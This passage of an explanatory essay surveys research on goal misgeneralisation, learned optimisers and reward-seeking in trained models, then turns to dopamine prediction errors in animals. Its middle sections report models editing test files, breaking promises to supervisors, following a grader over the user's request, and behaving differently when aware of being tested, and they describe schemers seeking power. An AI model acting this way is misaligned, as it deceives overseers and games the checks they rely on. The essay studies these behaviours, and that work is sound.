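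They also prove that a few unusual levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of levels separates the two goals. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and is optimal in all the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can't rule this policy out. The theorem shows only that training could produce the wrong goal, not how likely this is.

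One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so it is trained on more and more levels like that. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks at every positive fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used exact knowledge of the best possible return. When it had to estimate this from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. The method also needs a reward function that is correct in the unusual levels, which designers may have thought about least.

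It would help to know in advance which goal a system will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on one object, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though the training reward did not cover them. The researchers also fitted a score to each object for each agent. In pairs not used for the fitting, these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time.

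Shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Even for simple agents in mazes, it seems hard to give a general rule for which feature they will follow.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could produce an agent with quite different preferences. So an agent's latest reward function doesn't fully predict what it will pursue. Language models are also trained in several stages, but they may not behave like small maze agents.

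In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models by turning school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained models on these with GRPO, always putting the right answer at option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. The same model got about 67% right when its training questions had also been shuffled. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly still solved the problems, but the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone does not reliably protect against this failure.

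Some models worked out the right number and still chose A. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did this in 66% of answers, according to a language model used as a judge. The figure was only 19% under a stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the known answer. By either measure, the models had not simply forgotten how to do mathematics. Another 200 training steps on shuffled questions fully reversed the damage in some models and partly reversed it in others.

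"Always choose A" is barely a goal, and might be better described as a habit. The CoinRun agent at least adjusted its route around obstacles. These experiments show that a correct reward can leave behaviour in new situations undetermined, but they are much weaker evidence that the resulting system has a goal of its own.

### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a system could have a goal in a stronger sense. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. It might produce a network that is also an optimiser, searching through possible plans for ones that do well by some standard. They call gradient descent the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser.

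The training objective, which scores the network's behaviour from outside, can differ from the learned objective, which the network uses to compare its plans. Inner alignment means making the learned objective match the training objective, while outer alignment means making the training objective match what the designers want.

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, not on how well its behaviour scores. The program that contains a table of five medians gets full marks on five tests, but it doesn't search for anything. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments don't show that a network is an optimiser. The Sokoban networks are better candidates, because they compare possible routes before they act. One of them seemed to use a measure slightly different from its training reward, which would make that measure something like a learned objective.

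### The comparison with evolution

People who worry about learned objectives often point to evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but it produced animals that want food and company. Langosco and colleagues argue that we should expect this because food is easier to recognise than reproductive success, and an animal finds out much sooner whether it has got any. While conditions stay the same, an animal that pursues food and company will usually leave descendants too. When conditions change, it can get both without leaving descendants, as people can when they use contraception.

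Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that gradient descent should be expected to go wrong in the same way. Critics dispute the comparison on several grounds:

- *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects that natural selection had nobody in charge. Developers are more like dog breeders, who decide which traits they want and change their methods when they don't get them.
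- *The Evolution Argument Sucks* questions whether humans are a failure by evolution's standard at all. There are a great many of us, and it is far from obvious that a stronger desire for descendants would have led to more.
- A reader's comment on the same essay suggests comparing training with what a person learns in one lifetime from the brain's own reward signals, since both adjust a network little by little.
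- *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI company Mechanize, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy where they need evidence.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a written dialogue, one speaker accepts that evolution and gradient descent differ but denies that the difference matters. The speaker argues that human motives contain no concept of reproductive fitness, even though natural selection selected only for fitness.

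This point refutes the idea that a selection process must pass on its own criterion, but it is little evidence of how often a trained network will end up with a goal its developers dislike. The breeding comparison deserves more weight on that question, because developers can deliberately adjust the selection, for example by adding a few levels with the coin in the middle, and evolution could not. But breeders select on what they can see, and nobody who watched only the original training levels would have noticed anything wrong with the CoinRun agent.

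Training also differs from evolution in one way that makes the comparison less reassuring. Our ancestors could not have aimed at reproductive fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. But language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and training, so a model could in principle aim at reward itself.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to put these possibilities into one framework. It starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence when it changes the probabilities of actions by larger amounts and in more situations. Training strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward, so we should expect patterns that cause their own selection.

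A motivation, in their sense, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. To see which motivations training would favour, they draw a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Its main line runs like this:

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed, reward-model score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence after training} \to \text{later results}$$

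For any possible aim on the graph, one can ask whether pursuing it would also increase the pattern's influence after training. Some aims lie on side branches, such as a high number in the log files. A model pursuing that number gains influence if it can raise the number only by passing tests, but not if it edits the logs without changing the reward that training uses.

Three families of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. Consider again the faulty test that expects the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 2:

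| Family | Aim | Why it adds a special case for the faulty test | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers, including reward-seekers | Reward, its close causes, or influence itself | It earns reward or influence | Probably continues to do what would be selected |
| Schemers | A result of having influence, such as long-term power | It helps the model reach deployment | Tries to gain power when it can |
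| Kludges | A mixture of narrower aims and habits, such as passing every test | Passing tests is one of the aims | Depends on the mixture |

A model whose only goal is to write correct software doesn't add the special case, so it gets less reward. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that training on a flawed reward puts some pressure against the motives developers intend. Both gaps apply here, since the flaw changes which motives fit the reward best, and several motives fit it equally well.

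Behaviour in training can't separate the three families if all of them do whatever scores best. They submit the same programs and get the same scores. A developer can learn more from unusual situations. For example, the developer might credibly offer a high reward for some harmful or useless action. A reward-seeker accepts. A model that cares about its influence after training may refuse, because accepting could lead the developers to retrain it. But a model that simply dislikes harmful actions also refuses, so one such test leaves several explanations open. (The next section describes experiments on models that target their grader.)

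The result of training also depends on which patterns are likely to arise before training reinforces them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to a prior in Bayesian reasoning. There are conflicting arguments about which patterns are more likely. Many long-term goals are possible, and nearly all of them would give a model a reason to scheme, which favours schemers. But reasoning from a distant goal to the next line of code takes time, which favours reward-seekers over schemers and simple habits over both. A single general motive works better on unfamiliar tasks than a collection of habits, but if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a few habits might be enough. Pretraining also affects what a model tries. Many current models probably never try some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforces them.

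The model is best seen as a way of organising hypotheses. In this model, a "motivation" is a description that helps predict what an AI does, and it need not match any separate mechanism inside the AI. Any behaviour can be described in this way, by attributing to the AI a motive to do exactly what it does in each situation. The same problem arose with reward functions, where many different ones fitted the same behaviour.

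Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that their model won't be much use if an AI's motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. This seems to be a real concern, because the maze agents could develop different preferences if they were trained on the same two rewards in a different order. The basic graph also leaves out the developers' own checks. Developers who test an AI and retrain it when they dislike the results may select for the motives they intended, or for an AI that is good at hiding other motives.

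In May 2026 Mallen identified a larger omission, which is that an AI may change its aims by reflecting on them. Mallen thinks this might be the main cause of the AI's motives. Mallen also expects culture to matter, as it does for people, whose motives come from one another as well as from natural selection. If copies of a model can share memories and learn from each other's work, their aims could keep changing after the last reward.

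## Do trained models seek the reward itself?

A model trained on a reward might end up pursuing the reward itself. Its good behaviour would then depend on what it predicted a grader would check. Textbooks can make this sound inevitable because they describe RL as learning to maximise a numerical reward, but Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems will mostly care about other things.

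### The pizza test

Turner imagines an agent that gets reward for eating pizza and then must choose between the reward alone and the pizza alone. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward in cases like this. The definition covers only behavior, so a reward optimizer need not contain any representation of reward.

The essay predicts that deep RL, meaning RL with neural networks, will not produce agents whose main aim is reward. The argument starts from reward's role as a coefficient in the update. Someone going out for pizza might think that their friends are good company, that the shop is nearby and that it is time to take out their wallet. When the pizza triggers reward in the brain, these thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward would also become more likely, but only if the person had them and they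 helped lead to the pizza.

Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations lead the robot to recognise trash and pick it up. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its own parameters. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, which doesn't help if it cares about trash. It would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because if it spent its time pressing the button, it would stop tidying up.

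Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, as going right did in CoinRun, just as strongly as it selects for high reward. He is responding to the common argument that training should produce systems that want high reward because it selects for high reward.

Theorems that guarantee the best possible policy don't settle whether trained models seek reward either. They assume the learner finds out about every source of reward, however remote. A person who learned this way would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine. But people can decline to try it, and a robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

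Turner expected trained agents to care about reward to some extent, as people seem to. In a footnote, Turner guessed that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for the essay if pleasure is the brain's reward, because most people would then choose like reward optimizers in its own example. Turner doubted that pleasure and the brain's reward are the same.

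### Systems that do aim at reward

Some RL systems, such as MuZero, choose actions for their predicted reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning to predict what its actions will cause. With that limit, the essay covers most RL on language models but leaves out many planning agents.

Even a system that plans might not seek the reward value stored in the training computer. MuZero's search uses a learned prediction of reward, and board games don't teach it what would happen if someone overwrote the stored value. It would need a model of its own training before it could plan to interfere with that training.

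A more serious objection is that policy-gradient training can produce a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose a network plays many games of ten presses, each with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better button is chosen at random for each game. The network receives the reward from its last press as input. If it always presses the same button, its average total reward per game is 5. If it stays with a button after a reward and switches after no reward, the average is about 7.9. Training therefore favours the second strategy.

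The trained network will look for the better button in each new game, although its parameters no longer change. If an experimenter showed it false payments, it would choose buttons based on those. So ordinary policy-gradient training has produced a system that uses a reward signal to choose its actions, at least when that signal is among its inputs.

This doesn't always happen. The agent in the coloured-spheres task could also see its past rewards, but it had learned to copy its partner instead. An inner learner is more likely when the rewarded behaviour changes from task to task and the system has to work out which behaviour is rewarded. Turner's essay similarly allows that if a system trains on mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own special skills, but both could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward. Language models now train on a very wide range of tasks and graders.

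### What Turner changed and what Turner still predicts

Turner has since withdrawn one argument, which was that reward-seeking would have to develop early in RL to become a system's main aim, and that a system can't seek reward before it knows what reward is. This is plausible for people, who care about their friends long before they learn how the brain's reward system works. But a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before RL begins. If it already has thoughts about reward, RL can reinforce them.

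Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models have read that clever AIs try to get reward, and a model that thinks of itself as a clever AI might act accordingly. Turner still predicts that RL alone won't produce a reward optimiser, and says that the many reports of "reward hacking" don't refute this. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it hasn't tried to change the reward signal.

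Turner also doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it seeks the reward itself. A model that writes about getting a high reward might just mean doing well. It might be repeating something from its training text, or it might want the reward as a means to something else.

As evidence for the prediction, Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered, but weaker evidence that it didn't care about reward, because a model that did care might fail to think of tampering or expect someone to notice.

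Turner also says what would prove the prediction wrong. Somebody would have to publish a credible demonstration of an RL-trained system that meets three conditions:

- *Choice:* when it has to choose, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does this more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks.
- *Origin:* the behaviour comes from standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
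- *Target:* the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A further prediction is that RL won't produce such a system without help from what the model has read about AI. Researchers could refute this by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI, or in one after reliably removing the stereotype of the reward-seeking machine.

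### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere was enough to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. This remedy may fail when the wrong goal is the reward itself, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get full marks on any cases the developers add.

In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor checking a model in use. A model can seek reward more in coding than in conversation. The boat that circled for power-ups was not reward-seeking by this definition,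 because it did not represent a grader.

If a model seeks reward, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. The simplest way to change those beliefs would be to describe the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the description, or may recognise it as a test. When the prompt described a grader that rewarded a different code style from the one the user wanted, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and used the user's style.

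The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, so a model couldn't copy a response it had read about.

The claims were about three choices of Python style with no right answer. A program can build a list in one expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop. It can put text in single or double quotes. It can catch errors and carry on, or stop when something goes wrong.

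This experiment needs more than one belief, because a single belief can't show why the model changed its behaviour. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it might want the grader's approval, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

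In the final design, the documents set two preferences against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes comprehensions, users like loops}) - R(\text{grader likes loops, users like comprehensions})$$

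The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that always writes the same way. Shares close to 0% or 100% have little room to change, so for many comparisons the researchers first convert each share to its log-odds, $\ln \frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 93%.

They compared four parties, namely the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The documents about EU law described a fictional "Digital Code Clarity Act". EU law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to favor it. If later versions of a model were simply more responsive to any document about anyone's preferences, the gap between users and EU law should change as well as the gaps that involve the grader.

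To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points on comprehensions when the grader and users disagreed.

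On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b having favoured the grader before training. Training had still moved this version towards users. The method therefore seems better at showing whether a model has become more or less attentive to its grader than at showing whether it favours the grader or users overall.

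### The effect of more RL

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the RL training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The training aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

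On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

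Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model needs a file-editing tool to complete some code, but to get permission to use it, the model has to promise a supervisor that it never will. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

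| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finished tasks | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators.

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same set of documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

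The late checkpoint sometimes explained its choice. In one transcript the researchers hand-picked, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

The last experiment used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with RL on coding tasks, and they had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops in short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Learning only to edit tests would not explain a change in how the models build lists,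 so the training seems to have taught them a broader tendency to favour the grader's preferences.

The main limit on the o3 results is that the tested model had no safety training, so we can't use them to determine how the released model behaves. But gpt-oss-120b had safety training before its release and still had a gap of 33 points. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check for. If a model shows no gap, the reason may be that it doesn't seek reward or that it failed to recall the documents.

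### The results against Turner's test

The 87% figure doesn't meet Turner's condition about choice. In that experiment, breaking the promise was the way to finish the task, so the same action led to both reward and task completion.

The opposite case is closer to the pizza test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, so it usually gave up the task for the choice it thought would be rewarded. But it could have chosen honesty for other reasons, since the early checkpoint, which was much less sensitive to the grader, also kept its promise in most runs of this kind. The style experiments don't help settle this, because a program can work with either kind of quotation mark.

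In a more direct example from the study, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and disregard the request. This transcript was also hand-picked, so it shows that the model can make such choices, but not that it does so reliably across different tasks.

The o3 run fits the condition about origin quite well. It was ordinary RL on a commercial model, the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on, and it learned beliefs from documents that didn't show how to act on them.

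These models don't meet the condition about the target. A model that switches to double quotes leaves the reward signal alone, and one that breaks a promise deceives its supervisor rather than the grader. The Redwood models come closer, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. But training had rewarded this same trick, and one can describe it as an unintended way to pass the tests. The study also can't test Turner's further prediction about RL alone, because all these models had read about AI.

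Turner's prediction therefore hasn't been refuted, but it is narrower than the question that matters for safety. A model can leave its reward signal alone and still lie to its supervisor because it thinks the grader rewards a finished task.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety and performance report from June, describes how often one version of the model internally represented a grader while it trained on coding tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The version studied differed from both in ways that might affect the results.

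The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes a network's activations in words and a second reconstructs the activations from that description. Training the pair to reconstruct accurately makes the descriptions more informative, though they can still be wrong. For 50 random tokens from each training episode, the researchers had Claude judge whether the descriptions mentioned grading. They called awareness of the grader nominal if the model only represented that a grader existed, and exploitative if it represented how the grader would react to its actions.

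Grader awareness was common in the coding environments that Anthropic considered most open to exploitation of a model-based grader, and less common elsewhere. It was usually nominal, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only in the high-risk environments. The model rarely mentioned it in writing. Both kinds became more common during training. As a check, the researchers compared activations on a plain coding prompt with those on prompts that added a grader. The difference gave a direction in the network's activity, and episodes judged grader-aware lay further along it. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

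To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from it by shifting its activations in the opposite direction. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or say that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward. Representing a grader had therefore helped the model earn reward, so RL could reinforce thoughts about reward.

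However, steering changed how the model presented its work more than how it solved the problem, and the researchers saw no serious increase in bad behaviour. They also found little grader awareness in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use. When they edited training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits of presentation became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something other than grader awareness must also contribute to those habits.

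Anthropic concluded that the results were no cause for concern about the model's alignment, which is reasonable for the habits it measured. But it did not directly test whether learning to think about graders makes a model more willing to exploit them in general. The system card suggests testing this by steering a model towards grader awareness and checking whether its behaviour becomes more exploitative.

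Later reports partly update these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, measured how often the model wrote about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The model did so in most of the longer agentic coding episodes at the start of RL, and the rate stayed roughly constant throughout. This fits Turner's revised view that language models already think about reward when RL begins, although it doesn't show which earlier stage of training taught them to. In environments designed to teach good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

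Being aware of a grader also doesn't mean a model will cheat. In a large set of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and got rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures on a related tendency, awareness of being tested, in the next version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

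*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. The experiment also varied only one belief, so it can't rule out that the model took the line as a sign that the user cared about honest work.

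### Reward as an end and as a means

Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A terminal reward-seeker wants reward or approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its parameters or gaining influence later. Their method can't tell the two apart, because both do what they believe the grader rewards when a grader is present.

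Reward-seeking models may behave differently once supervision ends. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about. A terminal reward-seeker no longer has a grader's preferences to follow, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do. In an extreme case, a terminal reward-seeker might try to take control of the grading.

Neither kind would be easy to train away. If developers penalise a reward-seeker for lying in one type of task, it may learn only that graders check for lies in that type of task. It would then pass similar tests and still lie wherever it thought nobody was checking.

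Reward-seekers belong to a wider class that Mallen calls "fitness-seekers", AIs that aim to be selected or to achieve something closely tied to selection. In biology, fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes. The equivalent in the behavioural selection model is influence on the AI's behaviour after training. A schemer, by contrast, wants that influence only as a means to some other goal.

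These aims usually, but not always, lead to the same actions in training. Suppose developers score a coding model's work as usual but tell it that they will discard the score instead of training on it. A model that aims for high scores still has a reason to please the grader, but one that aims to preserve its present tendencies through training does not. Or suppose the developers train several versions and use a separate safety review to choose which one to release. A model that aims only for a high training score has no reason to care about the review, while one that aims for influence after release will try to pass it, as will a schemer.

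Researchers could adapt the paired documents to study this. One copy of a model would learn that developers train on every score, and the other that they throw the scores away. If both copies worked equally hard to please the grader, that would suggest the model valued the score itself. If only the first copy worked hard, the model would seem to care about how training changed it. That result wouldn't show whether the model wanted influence for its own sake or to use it for something else.

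## What plays the part of reward in animals?

Animals learn from rewards too, but nobody writes a reward function for them. A rat that finds cheese behind a door will go back to the door. If RL is a good model of the rat, something inside the rat must score the visit. The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release, though its activity looks more like a prediction error than a reward. A prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before.

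### Learning from prediction errors

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference (TD) learning in the 1980s as a way to learn a value function from such errors. When a learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The first two terms are a new estimate of the return from $s$, and $V(s)$ is the old one. The learner then adds $\alpha\,\delta$ to $V(s)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

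Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5. The animal expects nothing at first, so the first drop causes an error of 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. The second drop is 0.5 better than expected, so the value rises to 0.75, and the third drop raises it to 0.875.

The light also causes an error when it comes on. The animal expects nothing in particular just beforehand, so this error equals the light's current value.

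| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The error therefore moves from the juice to the light. If a tone then regularly came before the light, the error would move to the tone, because the light's value would teach the learner to value the tone, just as the juice taught it to value the light. So the learner doesn't have to wait until the end of a task to learn, or remember everything that led there.

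Prediction errors also explain an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, experimenters add a sound to the light and keep giving the food. The rat learns little or nothing about the sound, although food follows it every time. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this theory with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice would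 have come.

Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in this way. They fired similarly for juice and for a small piece of apple, as we would expect if the signal reduces different rewards to a single number. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts.

Later work, described in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, found that the size of the response depends on how far the reward differs from the prediction. When a reward comes late, firing dips at the expected time and bursts when the reward arrives. The response can't match the prediction error perfectly, because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, which leaves less room for negative errors than for positive ones. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the responses closely followed the TD error calculated from all the rewards still to come.

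Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. Researchers tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the best-known result. Experimenters repeated the blocking procedure in rats but stimulated the dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the added cue. The artificial burst had replaced the missing prediction error. Other experiments found that briefly silencing the neurons has the same effect on learning as a disappointing reward.

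### Errors about things other than reward

Some results don't fit this account so well. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues gave rats a reward and then a cue. The rats normally formed both an excitatory and an inhibitory association with the cue. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, neither association formed. If a pause in dopamine only taught rats that things were worse than expected, this should have strengthened the inhibitory association. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal that isn't tied to value.

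In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by removing the reward. They played 14 rats two pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D, and measured dopamine in two regions that receive it. Every cue produced a burst of dopamine at first, and the bursts shrank with repetition. The bursts to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster than those to A and C, and novelty alone would not explain this difference.

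In a second group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair after training. The response to B and D returned at once. In a third group of six, they swapped the second cues, so that A came before D and C before B. The response to B and D rose again, though more slowly.

The swap is the hardest of these results to explain with reward alone. B and D were equally familiar and neither had ever led to food, so exchanging them shouldn't change how much reward a rat expects, even if new cues are slightly rewarding because they might be informative. Costa and colleagues add that if the cues were rewarding, the response to A should have grown as A came to predict B, but it shrank. However, the groups were small, and the effect of the swap only just reached statistical significance.

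The same rats later received food after B. At the recording sites where dopamine had tracked the neutral cues, it now showed the classic pattern of reward prediction errors. In a final test, rats looked for food more during A than during C, though food had never followed either. They had evidently combined the facts that A leads to B and B leads to food. But the dopamine response to A and C was about the same, which the researchers had not expected.

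An earlier study found that dopamine neurons respond more to A in such a test. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* interprets this as a prediction of reward that the animal has inferred. On that reading, the error is still an error in predicting reward, but the prediction comes from a richer model of the world than simple TD learning provides. This explains the final test better than it explains the first phase, in which there was no reward to infer.

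### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose a rival theory. TD learning looks forward from a cue to what will follow. In their model, an animal that meets something important, such as food, looks back for what might have caused it. It learns how often the cue came before the reward and then, as *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* explains, converts this with Bayes' rule:

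$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose that in an hour a light comes on 20 times and food arrives 10 times, always after the light. The light precedes every reward, so the first term on the right is 1. Rewards are half as common as lights, so the chance of food after a light is 0.5.

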